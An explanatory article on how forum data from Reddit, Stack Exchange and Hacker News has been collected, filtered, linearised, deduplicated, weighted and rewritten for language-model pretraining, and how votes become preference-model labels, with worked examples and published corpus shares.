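# Reddit, Stack Overflow and other forum data as training material for language models

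## What forum data are, and how they entered training corpora

Forum data are the posts, comments, questions and answers that people write on public discussion sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow. Developers of large language models have drawn on these sites since at least 2019. Unlike reference text such as encyclopedias, textbooks and official documentation, most forum text has not been edited to be correct or complete. However, it comes with a record of which contributions other readers liked, which reference text lacks.

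### Pretraining, tokens and Common Crawl

A language model picks up most of its command of language during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word; GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, works with a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. For a text made of tokens s₁ to sₙ, the model's probability for the whole is

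p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

and pretraining pushes this product up across the corpus, meaning the whole collection of text. Nobody labels the text first, and nothing in the formula separates a true sentence from a false one. A model learns to continue a confident wrong answer from a forum by the same process that teaches it to continue an encyclopedia article. So it matters a good deal what goes into the corpus.

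*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open English corpus of 2,318 billion words, or 3,059 billion tokens, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) sorts the usual ingredients of general-purpose corpora into eight kinds: web pages, language texts, books, academic material, code, parallel translations, encyclopedias and social media, which includes both Reddit and Stack Exchange.

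Web pages make up most of the training data, and most of them come from Common Crawl, a public archive that has grown since 2007. By early 2024 it held more than 250 billion pages in 97 snapshots. Much of this is useless for training, and Liu and colleagues list advertisements, navigation bars, pornography and machine-generated spam among its contents. Soldaini and colleagues started with 175.1 terabytes from 25 snapshots and had 27.7 terabytes left after only selecting the English pages and deleting very common paragraphs.

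Developers therefore add smaller, cleaner sources to the web text and decide how often to train the model on each one. A source's mixing weight, its share of the training tokens, need not be proportional to its size, and for forum data it often hasn't been.

### How Reddit and Stack Exchange work

Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, each with its own topic. A user starts a thread with a submission, which may be text or a link to an outside page. Other users comment on the submission and reply to comments, so a busy thread branches like a tree. Users vote contributions up or down, and a contribution's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Scores contribute to a running total for each author, called karma. Volunteers moderate the subreddits and can remove posts. Authors can delete their own posts or label them "over 18".

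Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, the best known of which is Stack Overflow, for programmers. Its subjects run "from programming, to gardening, to Buddhism" (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021, *The Pile*). As on Reddit, volunteers moderate the sites, but threads have a more fixed structure. One user asks a question, others post answers, and readers vote on both the question and the answers. The asker can also mark one answer as accepted, meaning that it solved the problem. The accepted answer isn't always the one with the highest score, because the asker alone chooses it.

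Votes on these sites concentrate on a few answers. *HumanRankEval* (Gritta, Lampouras and Iacobacci, 2024) contains 7,000 questions from 14 topic areas of the network, with the top four answers to each. On average, an answer had about twice as many votes as the one ranked below it. The dataset includes only questions with at least 40 votes across the answers, so a typical question on a small site will have far fewer votes.

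The two sites also differed in how easily researchers could get their data. Stack Exchange published an anonymised dump of all user contributions under CC BY-SA, a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse if the author is credited and adaptations carry the same licence. Researchers mostly got Reddit posts from Pushshift, a third-party archive.

### Reddit as a filter: WebText and WebText2

The first prominent use of Reddit in pretraining drew on the web pages its users linked to, not their comments. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a dataset of these pages called WebText. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, explains that Common Crawl was big enough, but that much of it was unintelligible in their early experiments. They wanted pages that people had already sorted, and paying people to sort a full web scrape would have been exceptionally expensive.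 Reddit users had been doing something similar for free. *WebText Background*, from the later open version OpenWebText2, calls this "decentralized curation by design".

The procedure was simple:

1. Collect the outbound links that Reddit users had submitted up to December 2017, and keep those with at least 3 karma (here, the score of the submission). This left 45 million links.
2. Download the pages and extract their text.
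3. Remove duplicates and apply some rule-based cleaning, whose details OpenAI did not publish.
4. Delete every Wikipedia page, because many language-modelling tests use Wikipedia text and the overlap would muddy the results.

The filtered dataset contained slightly over 8 million documents, about 40 gigabytes of text. Three karma is a low threshold, and Radford and colleagues treated it only as a rough sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

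"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" speculates that a large enough model would learn to perform the tasks its training text happens to demonstrate, because doing so improves its predictions. In one WebText passage, for example, a man complains about the word "perfume" and gives the French word he likes better, which incidentally demonstrates translation. A corpus built from one kind of writing would contain fewer such demonstrations than a mixed collection like WebText.

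OpenAI used the idea again for GPT-3 in 2020, scraping links over a longer period to make WebText2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists 19 billion tokens of WebText2 and 410 billion tokens of filtered Common Crawl. WebText2 was under 4% of the collected text but 22% of the training mix, compared with 3% for English Wikipedia. OpenAI sampled the sources it considered better more often, and accepted that the model would see some documents two or three times. The paper reports 2.9 passes over WebText2, but a 22% share of 300 billion training tokens works out nearer 3.5, so one of the two figures is presumably imprecise.

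That 22% is the share of GPT-3's training mix that came from WebText2, which holds pages that Reddit users linked to, such as news stories and blog posts, rather than text the users wrote. Liu and colleagues classify the original WebText as social media, with Reddit as its source, which can obscure this distinction. Reddit's votes still had a large influence on the training mix, because they determined which pages went into WebText2.

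Other developers used the same method. Gao and colleagues at EleutherAI, an open research group, built OpenWebText2 from Reddit submissions up to 2020. It made up 10.01% of the Pile, an 825-gibibyte corpus that they released publicly in full.

### Training on the posts themselves

Some developers wanted the conversations too, at first for chatbots. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), the BlenderBot paper, describes pretraining on 1.5 billion Reddit comments from Pushshift, dating up to July 2019. The model learned to write each comment given the thread leading up to it.

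The Pile added question-and-answer text from Stack Exchange, which makes up 5.13% of the mix. Gao and colleagues hoped it would make models better at answering questions. Another 0.62% is comment trees from Hacker News, a link-sharing site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, and 0.88% is chat logs from support channels for the Ubuntu operating system. None of the Pile's 22 components consists of Reddit posts. Reddit was used only to select the web pages in one component, OpenWebText2.

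Google gave forum conversations a far larger share. *LaMDA* (2022), on a 137-billion-parameter dialogue model, reports that 50% of the pretraining data came from conversations on public forums: 1.12 billion dialogues with 13.39 billion turns. Another 12.5% came from programming sites, including question-and-answer sites and tutorials. The researchers chose this mix to make the model better at conversation, and left open how it affected other skills. PaLM, Google's larger general-purpose model of the same year, also drew 50% of its training data from "social media conversations". That phrase gives very little indication of which sites were used, and *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) quotes it as an example of undocumented data.

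Meta used different forum data for two language models released nine months apart. For OPT, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) trained on Reddit threads from Pushshift, keeping only the longest chain of comments in each. They also took Hacker News and OpenWebText2 from the Pile but left out Stack Exchange. They dropped Pile components that made training less stable or seemed unsuitable, but don't specify which reason applied to each. For LLaMA, Touvron and colleagues used no Reddit threads, but included 78 gigabytes of data from the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites. This made up 2% of the training mix, compared with 4.5% for Wikipedia.

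In hindsight, the OPT documentation shows strikingly little concern for the people who had written the posts. The datasheet has standard questions on whether those people had been told that Meta was collecting their text and whether they had consented. Meta's researchers answered "N/A" to both.

In 2024, Soldaini and colleagues included Reddit in Dolma, an open corpus meant to resemble the training mixtures of closed developers, as far as those were known. An earlier open attempt to reproduce LLaMA's data had left Reddit out. Dolma contains 377 million Reddit documents and 89 billion Reddit tokens, about twenty times as many tokens as it has from Wikipedia and Wikibooks together.

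### The published shares

All of these models are long outdated, but their documentation is still the best public record of how much forum text went into well-known models.

| Model or corpus | Year | Forum source | Share of the mix | Wikipedia's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Pages linked from Reddit (WebText) | 100% | 0% (removed) |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Pages linked from Reddit (WebText2) | 22% | 3% |
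| The Pile | 2021 | Pages linked from Reddit (OpenWebText2) | 10.01% | 1.53% |
| The Pile | 2021 | Stack Exchange | 5.13% | 1.53% |
| The Pile | 2021 | Hacker News | 0.62% | 1.53% |
| LaMDA | 2022 | Public forum conversations | 50% | 12.5% |
| OPT | 2022 | Reddit threads, Hacker News, pages linked from Reddit | No figure per source | No figure |
| LLaMA | 2023 | Stack Exchange | 2% | 4.5% |
| Dolma | 2024 | Reddit posts and comments | 2.9% | 0.14% (with Wikibooks) |

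The percentages are in different units. Gao and colleagues count bytes, Brown and colleagues count training examples, and the Dolma figures here are shares of the corpus's tokens. Soldaini and colleagues also give a lower Reddit total of 80 billion tokens in one passage, which would make the share 2.6%. Even so, text that forum users wrote themselves has a single-digit share wherever the table gives a figure, except for LaMDA. This pattern doesn't hold for every model, since half of PaLM's mix was social media conversations and BlenderBot's pretraining text was Reddit discussion.

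The shares in the table are also minimums, because Common Crawl archives forum pages too, and the table counts those that survive filtering as web text. *GLaM* (2021) describes web pages as ranging from professional writing down to "low-quality comment and forum pages". Google's researchers trained a small classifier to score pages by quality and select the better ones, then added forums to the mix as a separate source. They set the mixing weights partly by how well each source performed in a smaller model, so they evidently expected some forum text to be useful.

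### Who still publishes a mixture

In 2020 OpenAI published a table of training data sources and their weights for its flagship model, but by 2023 it no longer did so. Soldaini and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2024 and found that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their data, in some cases not even the size of the corpus. Many developers of downloadable models were hardly more open about the data. The review lists Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen as models released without the training data or enough detail to reproduce it. The change is clearest with Llama 2, because Meta had published LLaMA's full table only months before.

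Full disclosure has continued mainly among research groups and smaller developers. Stability AI's *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024) lists all its training sets with sampling weights and criticizes comparable reports for often omitting them. In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues released 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. The group included people from EleutherAI, the Allen Institute and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. *NeoMME* (September 2026) gave weights for all 58 datasets in its text mixture. The largest weight among its mainly English web sources, 0.168, went to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value. Any forum pages that passed that filter are not listed separately.

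NeoMME, however, is a model for search and document matching, not a chatbot. No comparable public table exists for the commercial chatbots most people use, so outsiders can't say whether Reddit makes up 1% or 20% of a chatbot's training data, or how its developer weighted Stack Overflow against official programming documentation.

*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) gives a partial view of OpenAI's training data by estimating the mix of text used to build its published tokenizers. These tokenizers build their vocabularies by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, so the order of the merges reflects which pairs were common in the text. The method estimates the mix by comparing that order with samples of known kinds of text. It puts GPT-2's data at 99.1% English, which is consistent with OpenAI having filtered WebText to be English-only. For GPT-3.5 it estimates 62.6%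 code, and for GPT-4o 39% non-English text and 7.4% books.

These estimates describe only the text OpenAI used to build each tokenizer, which may differ from the text the model later trained on. The categories are also too broad to isolate forum data. A Stack Overflow answer is part code and part English prose, and a Reddit comment in Spanish would count as non-English text.

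## How threads are turned into training text

Companies that keep their training mixtures secret also publish little about how they prepare forum text. The useful descriptions come from more open projects: the Pile, LLaMA, Dolma, and YuLan, a 12-billion-parameter model that a team at Renmin University of China finished training in January 2024. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025, shows how some of the steps have changed since.

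One invented thread will serve as an example. A Stack Overflow user asks how to remove duplicates from a Python list while keeping the items in order, and gets four answers:

- Score 12, accepted: a one-line solution that uses a dictionary, with a long paragraph on why it keeps the order.
- Score 4: a short loop that also works, with no explanation.
- Score 1: a suggestion to convert the list to a set, which removes the duplicates but loses the order.
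- Score −2: a complaint that the asker should have searched the site first.

### Getting hold of the posts

The Stack Exchange dump is the easiest source to work with. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe it in *YuLan* as one zipped archive per site, with separate records for posts, users, votes, comments, tags and edit history. A developer who parses the example thread from the dump gets five clean posts, each with a score, and a marker showing which answer the asker accepted.

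Pushshift's Reddit archive took more work because submissions and comments were in separate sets of files, so developers who wanted whole threads had to reassemble them. According to *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020), the archive held 651.8 million submissions and 5.6 billion comments from 2.9 million subreddits, posted between June 2005 and April 2019. Reddit has since restricted both Pushshift and its own data service, as the section on pricing explains.

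Some sites let programs request posts through an application programming interface (API). Gao and colleagues collected Hacker News this way for the Pile. They took story numbers from a copy of the site in Google's BigQuery database, but the copy lacked some information, so they fetched the text of the stories and comments from the official API.

Most other forums enter a corpus through a web crawl. Common Crawl distributes each page as both raw HTML and extracted plain text. Neither version has a structured field for scores or accepted answers, so in practice the score-based rules described below work only on dumps and archives. A popular Stack Overflow thread can easily enter a corpus twice, once from the dump and again from the crawl.

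### Why web extractors lose comments

A forum page contains menus, login prompts, user badges and other material besides the posts. Gao and colleagues counted repeated word sequences in Common Crawl and found roughly 180,000 copies of one line of forum-software text, "select the forum that you want to visit from the selection below". Developers use a program called an extractor to keep a page's main content and delete the rest.

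Extractors mostly follow hand-written rules, and researchers have mostly tested them on news articles, where reader comments usually count as clutter. Extractors can find these comments because web designers give page elements class names for styling, and the names for comment elements often contain "comment". A rule that deletes such elements works well on a newspaper site but deletes the thread on a forum.

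Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, measured how much this matters. The benchmark has 2,008 recent web pages of seven types, each with a reference text that a language model drafted and a person reviewed. Foley ran 13 extractors and compared the words each one returned with the words in the reference. Precision (P) is the share of returned words that belong in the reference, recall (R) is the share of the reference that the extractor recovered, and the score combines them:

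F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Extractor | Articles | Forum pages |
|---|---|---|
| rs-trafilatura | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| MinerU-HTML | 0.928 | 0.794 |
| Trafilatura | 0.924 | 0.575 |
| dom-smoothie | 0.903 | 0.520 |
| ReaderLM-v2 | 0.880 | 0.589 |
| Resiliparse | 0.871 | 0.758 |

These scores come from 113 forum pages, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Foley also wrote rs-trafilatura and tuned it on the same pages, which inflates its score. But Trafilatura's drop from 0.924 to 0.575 is far too large to be noise. Trafilatura is the extractor used to build FineWeb, a well-known open web corpus.

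The F1 score ignores word order, so an extractor could return a thread's answers in the wrong order, or run one user's signature into the next user's post, and still get a perfect score. The extracted plain text also tends to lose the indentation that shows who was replying to whom.

The extractor jusText, which Nvidia used for its Nemotron-CC corpus, sorts blocks of text by their length, link density and frequency of common words such as "the", according to *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026). A reply that is a single line of code can be lost because it does badly on those measures. In the paper's experiments on pages with code blocks, models trained on jusText's output scored up to 3.6 percentage points lower on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, than models trained on the output of two other extractors.

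They also ran the same filtering pipeline on the output of Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText. Only 39% of the pages that passed the filters did so with more than one extractor. This is probably because the quality classifier scores the extracted text, so a page may fail if the extractor drops its best paragraphs. Combining the three sets of pages gave up to 71% more tokens than the standard pipeline, or 58% after another round of deduplication, and models trained on the combined data did about as well on standard tests. This result covers web pages in general, but it suggests that the amount of forum discussion in a web corpus depends heavily on the choice of extractor, which developers usually make for other reasons, such as speed.

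Developers can avoid the problem by using Common Crawl's own plain text, as Soldaini and colleagues did for the web part of Dolma. That text keeps most of the comments but also the menus. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that, on a sample of 900,000 pages, Resiliparse and Trafilatura both produced documents less than half as long as Common Crawl's.

### Which posts survive

With a dump or an archive, developers can choose posts by score. The example thread comes out differently in each project.

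| Project | Answers kept | Form of the training text |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 12 and 4 | Question marked "Q:", each answer marked "A:" |
| LLaMA | 12, 4, 1 and −2 | Answers in order of score, highest first |
| YuLan | 12 and 4 | Accepted answer first, then the others by score |

For the Pile, Gao and colleagues took the top three answers with at least three upvotes (presumably a score of three or more). The cap of three makes no difference here, because only two answers reach the minimum. They left out all metadata, so the training text includes neither the scores nor which answer the asker accepted. They added the "Q:" and "A:" markers because work on GPT-3 had shown that models can learn a task from a few examples in a consistent format.

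Touvron and colleagues removed the HTML tags from LLaMA's Stack Exchange data and sorted the answers by score. They mention no minimum score, so low-scoring answers apparently went into training too. The order might hint to a model that later answers are worse, though nothing in the text would label them that way.

Zhu and colleagues kept answers with a score of four or more, put the accepted answer first and then took the top five. They chose the minimum of four after reading random samples of answers at each score level, which is more checking than the other two projects describe. Because the score filter came first, it would have removed the set suggestion even if the asker had accepted it, perhaps after a quick test in which the order happened to look right. That would be a good outcome here, but on a small site with few voters the same rule would throw out correct accepted answers.

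The YuLan description says that scores range from 0 to 10, but Stack Exchange scores have no such limits, and two of the four scores in the example fall outside that range. Either the team rescaled the scores, in which case a score of 4 doesn't mean what it does on Stack Exchange, or the description is wrong.

Reddit needs more filtering, because much of it is jokes, one-line replies and arguments. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues adapted the filters from *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* (2019) and removed:

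- comments under 500 characters and submissions under 400, as well as anything over 40,000;
- comments with a score below 3;
- posts that their authors had deleted, that moderators had removed, or that carried the "over 18" label;
- everything from 26,123 subreddits that Reddit had banned or that had a lot of adult content, including any where more than 10% of posts carried an adult label.

The Dolma paper sets a lower minimum length for Reddit submissions than for comments because submissions looked better in a manual check. It also filters by score, on the grounds that low-scoring comments are more likely to sit deep inside a thread or provoke angry exchanges. It doesn't claim that the score measures accuracy.

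Together these rules remove most of the data. Pushshift already held about 6.25 billion submissions and comments by April 2019, and Dolma, which covers four more years, kept 377 million Reddit documents, less than about 6% of the total. If the example thread had been on Reddit, the rules would have removed the two low-scoring answers and the 4-point loop, which is correct but much shorter than 500 characters. The length rule selects for explanations over bare solutions, but also for wordiness.

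Soldaini and colleagues also used a classifier to filter out toxic text. In their tests on web pages, a strict setting removed 29 to 35% of the text and generally produced better models than a lenient one, which removed 5.5 to 7.3%. They chose the lenient setting because the strict one would have left them short of their target of three trillion tokens.

For YuLan, Zhu and colleagues went further with data from Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site, and judged authors as well as answers. They added up each user's upvotes, thanks, bookmarks and followers, and treated users above a certain total as high-quality. They kept only highly upvoted answers from these users. Answers also had to be at least 200 Chinese characters long, or 100 if a high-quality user had written them. These rules don't quite fit together, since a separate limit for high-quality users would be pointless if every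 remaining author was already high-quality. The description also omits the reputation threshold and the number of upvotes required.

The filters were meant to remove advertising, marketing and biased opinion. An author's record helps because new answers haven't had time to collect votes and promotional accounts can buy them. But follower counts measure popularity, and a specialist who answers three questions a year would fail a filter based on them. The team also dropped answers that contained the word "editor" more than twice, as likely promotion, and deleted sentences starting with "image source". These text rules removed only about 2% of the original data, so the reputation and vote filters probably did most of the filtering.

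### Turning a tree into a sequence

A language model processes text from beginning to end, so a developer has to flatten a branching thread into one or more sequences, a step called linearisation. This is easy for Stack Exchange, where a question and its answers form only two levels, but harder for Reddit's comment trees. If the example thread had been on Reddit, the person who suggested a set might have argued with the asker for ten comments about whether order matters.

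For OPT, Meta's researchers kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which cut their Reddit data by 66%. In the example, this would keep the argument about sets and discard the best answer, since a chain's length has little to do with its quality.

*A Repository of Conversational Datasets* keeps much more of each thread by turning every reply into a training example, with the path of comments above it as context. Its Reddit source contained 3.7 billion comments in 256 million threads from 2015 to 2018 alone. The format suits a model that only has to choose the right reply to a conversation. It would be wasteful as plain pretraining text, because comments near the top of a busy thread would be repeated in every path that ran through them.

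Gao and colleagues rejected that method for Hacker News because it produces near-duplicates, and the single chain because it discards too much. Instead, they start a chain at every top-level comment and, at each step, follow the reply that has the most replies of its own. In the example, this would keep all four answers and the argument, and drop only the side branches. Each document opens with the story's title, link and author, and each comment carries its author's username.

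Soldaini and colleagues ran an experiment to choose a format for Dolma's Reddit data. They compared three:

- Single posts: every submission and every comment is a separate document, with no link to the thread it came from.
- Partial threads: comments from the same thread form a dialogue, up to a maximum depth, and submissions stay separate.
- Full threads: a submission and all its comments form one document, with indentation, as in computer code, to show the depth of each reply.

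They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each version, using up to 150 billion tokens. Single posts gave the best results on their tests. The paper shows the gap in training curves but doesn't give a figure for it in the text. They suggest that single posts did better because dialogue formatting brings in unhelpful material, such as short and repeated comments.

This result is surprising if the point of forum data is conversation, because in the single-post format the 12-point answer becomes a freestanding note about Python dictionaries, and the model never sees the question. But there are good reasons not to generalise from it. The tests were mostly multiple-choice and yes/no questions about science, everyday situations and short passages, and none required a model to hold a conversation. The models were also tiny by current standards, and Soldaini and colleagues warn that choices made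 at that size may not suit larger models. A fair reading is that, in 2024, joining up Reddit threads didn't help a small model with general knowledge and reasoning.

### Removing copies and personal data

Forum text often repeats because people repost questions, other websites copy whole threads, and Reddit users paste the same joke ("copypasta") into hundreds of discussions. For Dolma's Reddit data, Soldaini and colleagues removed exact copies of whole posts. On web pages they also removed repeated paragraphs, but they considered Reddit posts too short for that.

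Exact matching misses a copy with small changes. Imagine a website that republishes the Python thread under a new headline and leaves out the complaint. To catch this, developers treat each document as a set of short word sequences and measure the overlap between two sets, A and B, with the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity ranges from 0 for documents with nothing in common to 1 for identical documents. Gao and colleagues estimated that comparing every pair directly would have taken them several hundred thousand years, so they used a method called MinHash. It uses a hash function to assign a number to every word sequence in a document and stores only the smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so repeating this with several hash functions gives an estimate of the similarity from a handful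 of stored numbers. Documents with matching numbers go into the same group, and only documents within a group need comparing.

With ten hash functions and a threshold of about 0.5, Gao and colleagues found that 28% of the pages linked from Reddit and 26% of their Common Crawl pages were duplicates. They didn't have enough memory to look for copies across the whole Pile, so a Stack Exchange thread from the dump could also be present as a crawled page.

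Deduplication has become more thorough since then. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. From each group of near-copies they kept the page with the latest crawl date, which for a forum thread is probably the version with the most replies. They then deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one copy of each, which removed another 14% of the text. This last step should catch long forum headers and long quotations of earlier posts, but it would miss a short standard line like the one Gao and colleagues found.

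Personal information is harder to find than duplicates. Dolma was too big to check with a language model, so Soldaini and colleagues wrote search patterns for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They replaced each match with a placeholder in web pages that had five or fewer, and deleted pages that had more. Reddit posts are short, so they deleted any post with a match. In their tests on web data, deleting documents instead of replacing the matches had no effect on model performance, as one would expect when the choice affected about 0.02% of documents.

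These patterns don't recognise names, or a post in which someone mentions their town, employer and illness. Such combinations may be the bigger risk on forums. Ettinger and colleagues used language models to look for them in Olmo 3's scientific PDFs, and removed 4.9% of the documents. But their rule kept the kinds of documents meant for the public, so it would probably keep a forum post.

### Setting the weight

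The last decision before training is how much weight to give each source, and the older projects mostly relied on judgement. For the Pile, Gao and colleagues gave extra weight to academic text, which they considered the best, and to small sources that would otherwise have had little effect. They used the Stack Exchange data twice. LLaMA's training made 1.03 passes over Stack Exchange and 2.45 over Wikipedia. YuLan's training made one pass over question-and-answer forums, which made up 1.5% of the mix, and three over encyclopedias. All three teams repeated reference or academic text, but only the Pile's team also repeated forum text.

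Ettinger and colleagues replaced much of this judgement with measurement:

1. They trained many very small models, of 30 million parameters, each on a different random mixture of the sources. A typical run used five times as many models as there were sources.
2. They tested every model and fitted a formula for each task that predicted the model's error from the mixing weights.
3. They searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted error, averaged over all the tasks.

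In symbols, with weights w = (w₁, …, wₖ) and a predicted error fₜ(w) for each of T tasks, the search minimises

(1/T) × (f₁(w) + … + f_T(w)), subject to wᵢ ≤ r × nᵢ / N

Here nᵢ is the number of tokens available from source i, N is the length of the training run, and r is the largest number of times the model may repeat a source, set at roughly four to seven. The error is in bits per byte, a measure of how badly the model predicts the correct text.

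Because of the limit on repetition, a forum dump of fixed size must shrink as a share of the mix as training runs grow, however good it is. LLaMA's Stack Exchange text came to about 27 billion tokens. Seven passes over that text would make up only about 3% of a run of six trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's budget.

Olmo 3 has no separate weight for forum text. Its pretraining sources are web pages, scientific PDFs, code, mathematics, and Wikipedia with Wikibooks. Reddit, which was a separate source in Dolma, is no longer a source. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web pages by topic, not format, so a forum thread about Python counts as software development, alongside official documentation and blog posts. The search raised the weight of software and science pages sharply, which must have brought in some forum threads, but the published weights don't show how much forum text was included.

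Reddit also influenced the selection of web pages through the quality classifier, which the team trained to recognize good text partly using ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from the subreddit "Explain Like I'm Five". Pages that resemble those answers were therefore more likely to get a high score, and the highest-scoring pages could be repeated up to seven times in the model's training.

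### Rewriting posts as questions

Developers have recently started to have another language model rewrite raw posts and train on the output. This model can remove greetings, signatures and quarrels, and it produces a consistent format, so developers don't have to linearise the thread.

Olmo 3's training data includes a set of this kind, called Reddit-to-Flashcards. Ettinger and colleagues picked subreddits on academic subjects and had GPT-4o mini turn submission-comment pairs into multiple-choice questions, in seven formats for variety. They made a similar set, Wiki-to-RCQA, by having Qwen2.5 32B write questions and answers about Wikipedia passages, following rules like those researchers give human question writers.

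Both sets of questions went into midtraining, a short stage after the main pretraining in which the model is trained on 100 billion tokens of selected text. The Reddit questions made up 5.9% of those tokens and the Wikipedia questions 3.0%. The Reddit set has 101 million items averaging under 60 tokens, so little more than a question and its answer options is left of each discussion.

The team tested each set by training a model further on about 10 billion tokens, some of them from the new set, and comparing it with a model trained only on web pages. When half the tokens came from the Reddit questions, the model gained over 2 points on a group of multiple-choice tests outside science and mathematics, and 3 points on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The Wikipedia questions raised scores by nearly 2 points on a different group of tests, mostly in reading comprehension.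 The two gains can't be used to rank Reddit against Wikipedia, because both the question formats and the tests differed.

It is also unclear how much of the Reddit gain came from Reddit's content, because MMLU and the new training set both consist of multiple-choice questions. Zhu and colleagues had found that YuLan's MMLU results stayed close to random guessing until they added more exam material to its training. They argued that ordinary text rarely contains multiple-choice questions, so part of the benefit is familiarity with the format. Training on the same Reddit posts without rewriting them would help separate the effects of content and format, but the reported comparison was with web pages.

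Rewriting can also hide mistakes. Given the Python question and the set suggestion, GPT-4o mini might detect the error, or it might write a neat question with the wrong option marked as correct. The original thread at least included a better answer and a low score as warnings, which a flashcard made from a single comment lacks.

Rewriting does not always help. Ettinger and colleagues also tried five datasets that Nvidia made by having a model rewrite web pages in different styles. The question-and-answer version improved results and went into Olmo 3. The other four, which included condensed versions and lists of facts, did worse than ordinary web pages, and the team left them out.

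## How votes and accepted answers are used as quality labels

The filters described so far use votes to decide which posts a model trains on. Votes can also serve as labels, because each one records a reader's judgment of a particular answer, which developers would otherwise have to buy. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of one human comparison at about $1.30. The 7,000 questions in HumanRankEval came with more than 700,000 unpaid votes.

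### From votes to preference pairs

A preference pair is two answers to the same question, with a label saying which one people preferred. Developers use such pairs to train a preference model, also called a reward model, which reads a question with an answer and outputs a single number r. Better answers should get higher numbers. Nobody has to decide what the right number is, because the loss for each pair depends only on the gap between the two:

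L = log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good))

If the preference model gives both answers the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred answer scores two points higher and rises to 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, with the strongest push on pairs the model ranks the wrong way round. Developers can then use the preference model to pick the best of several drafts, or to supply the reward when they train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

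Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, worked out a way to make pairs from Stack Exchange. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added 1 if the asker had accepted it. Answers with negative votes got −1. ("Upvotes" must mean the net score here, since a count of upvotes can't be negative.) The Python thread from the previous section comes out like this:

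| Answer | Score on the site | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, accepted | 12 | log₂ 13 = 3.70, rounded to 4, plus 1 | 5 |
| Loop | 4 | log₂ 5 = 2.32, rounded to 2 | 2 |
| Set | 1 | log₂ 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Complaint | −2 | negative | −1 |

Askell and colleagues sampled only one pair of differently labeled answers per question, although four different labels allow six pairs. They skipped questions without two such answers and still ended up with 5.8 million training pairs.

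The rounding removes many small differences in votes. Answers with 2, 3 or 4 votes all get the label 2, and those with 11 to 21 votes all get a 4. Accepting an answer raises its label about as much as doubling its votes. If the asker had accepted the answer that suggested a set, which loses the order, it would have received the same label as the loop, which works.

### What the pairs teach

Purpose-made preference datasets often contain only thousands of pairs. Askell and colleagues therefore tried an extra stage between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, in which a preference model first trains on a large public dataset. They compared three sources:

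- Stack Exchange, with the 5.8 million pairs above.
- Reddit, with 1.1 million pairs. Each pair is two comment chains that differ only in the last comment, and the one with more upvotes counts as better. They used a hand-picked list of subreddits, which ranged from r/AskHistorians to r/Showerthoughts.
- Wikipedia, with 1.4 million pairs. Each is a passage before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism, and the restored version counts as better.

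They then fine-tuned the models on tasks that had little to do with forums: choosing the better of two summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of a description (the HellaSwag test), and answering five kinds of moral question. All three sources helped when fine-tuning data were scarce. With a mixture of the three and 500 fine-tuning pairs, the gain was clear only for models above about a billion parameters, and it shrank with 5,000 pairs.

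The vandalism pairs involve no votes, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on popularity itself. The models also seem to have learned much the same thing from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Combining a model pretrained on one with a model pretrained on the other raised accuracy on the summaries by only about 0.5%.

Other results from the same work suggest that the ranking by votes was not the most useful part of the data. The researchers converted each pair into two simpler ones, which trained the model to label the better answer "good" and the worse answer "bad". Training on these gave higher accuracy than training on the original ranked pairs, by an average of 5% with 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2% with 5,000. They suggest that a ranking learned from forum votes may conflict with the ranking in the new task, so the model has to unlearn it. An experiment with an artificial ranking of symbols,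 shuffled by different amounts, fitted this explanation.

They also tried replacing the less popular Reddit comment in each pair with text from a language model. Training on these pairs transferred significantly better to HellaSwag and somewhat better to summaries, with mixed results on the moral questions. But HellaSwag's wrong answers are machine-written, so much of the gain there may come from learning to spot machine text.

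The preference loss also worked badly on its own, and helped only once the researchers added ordinary next-token training on the better answer. They suspected that without this training, the model could rely on trivial features such as length.

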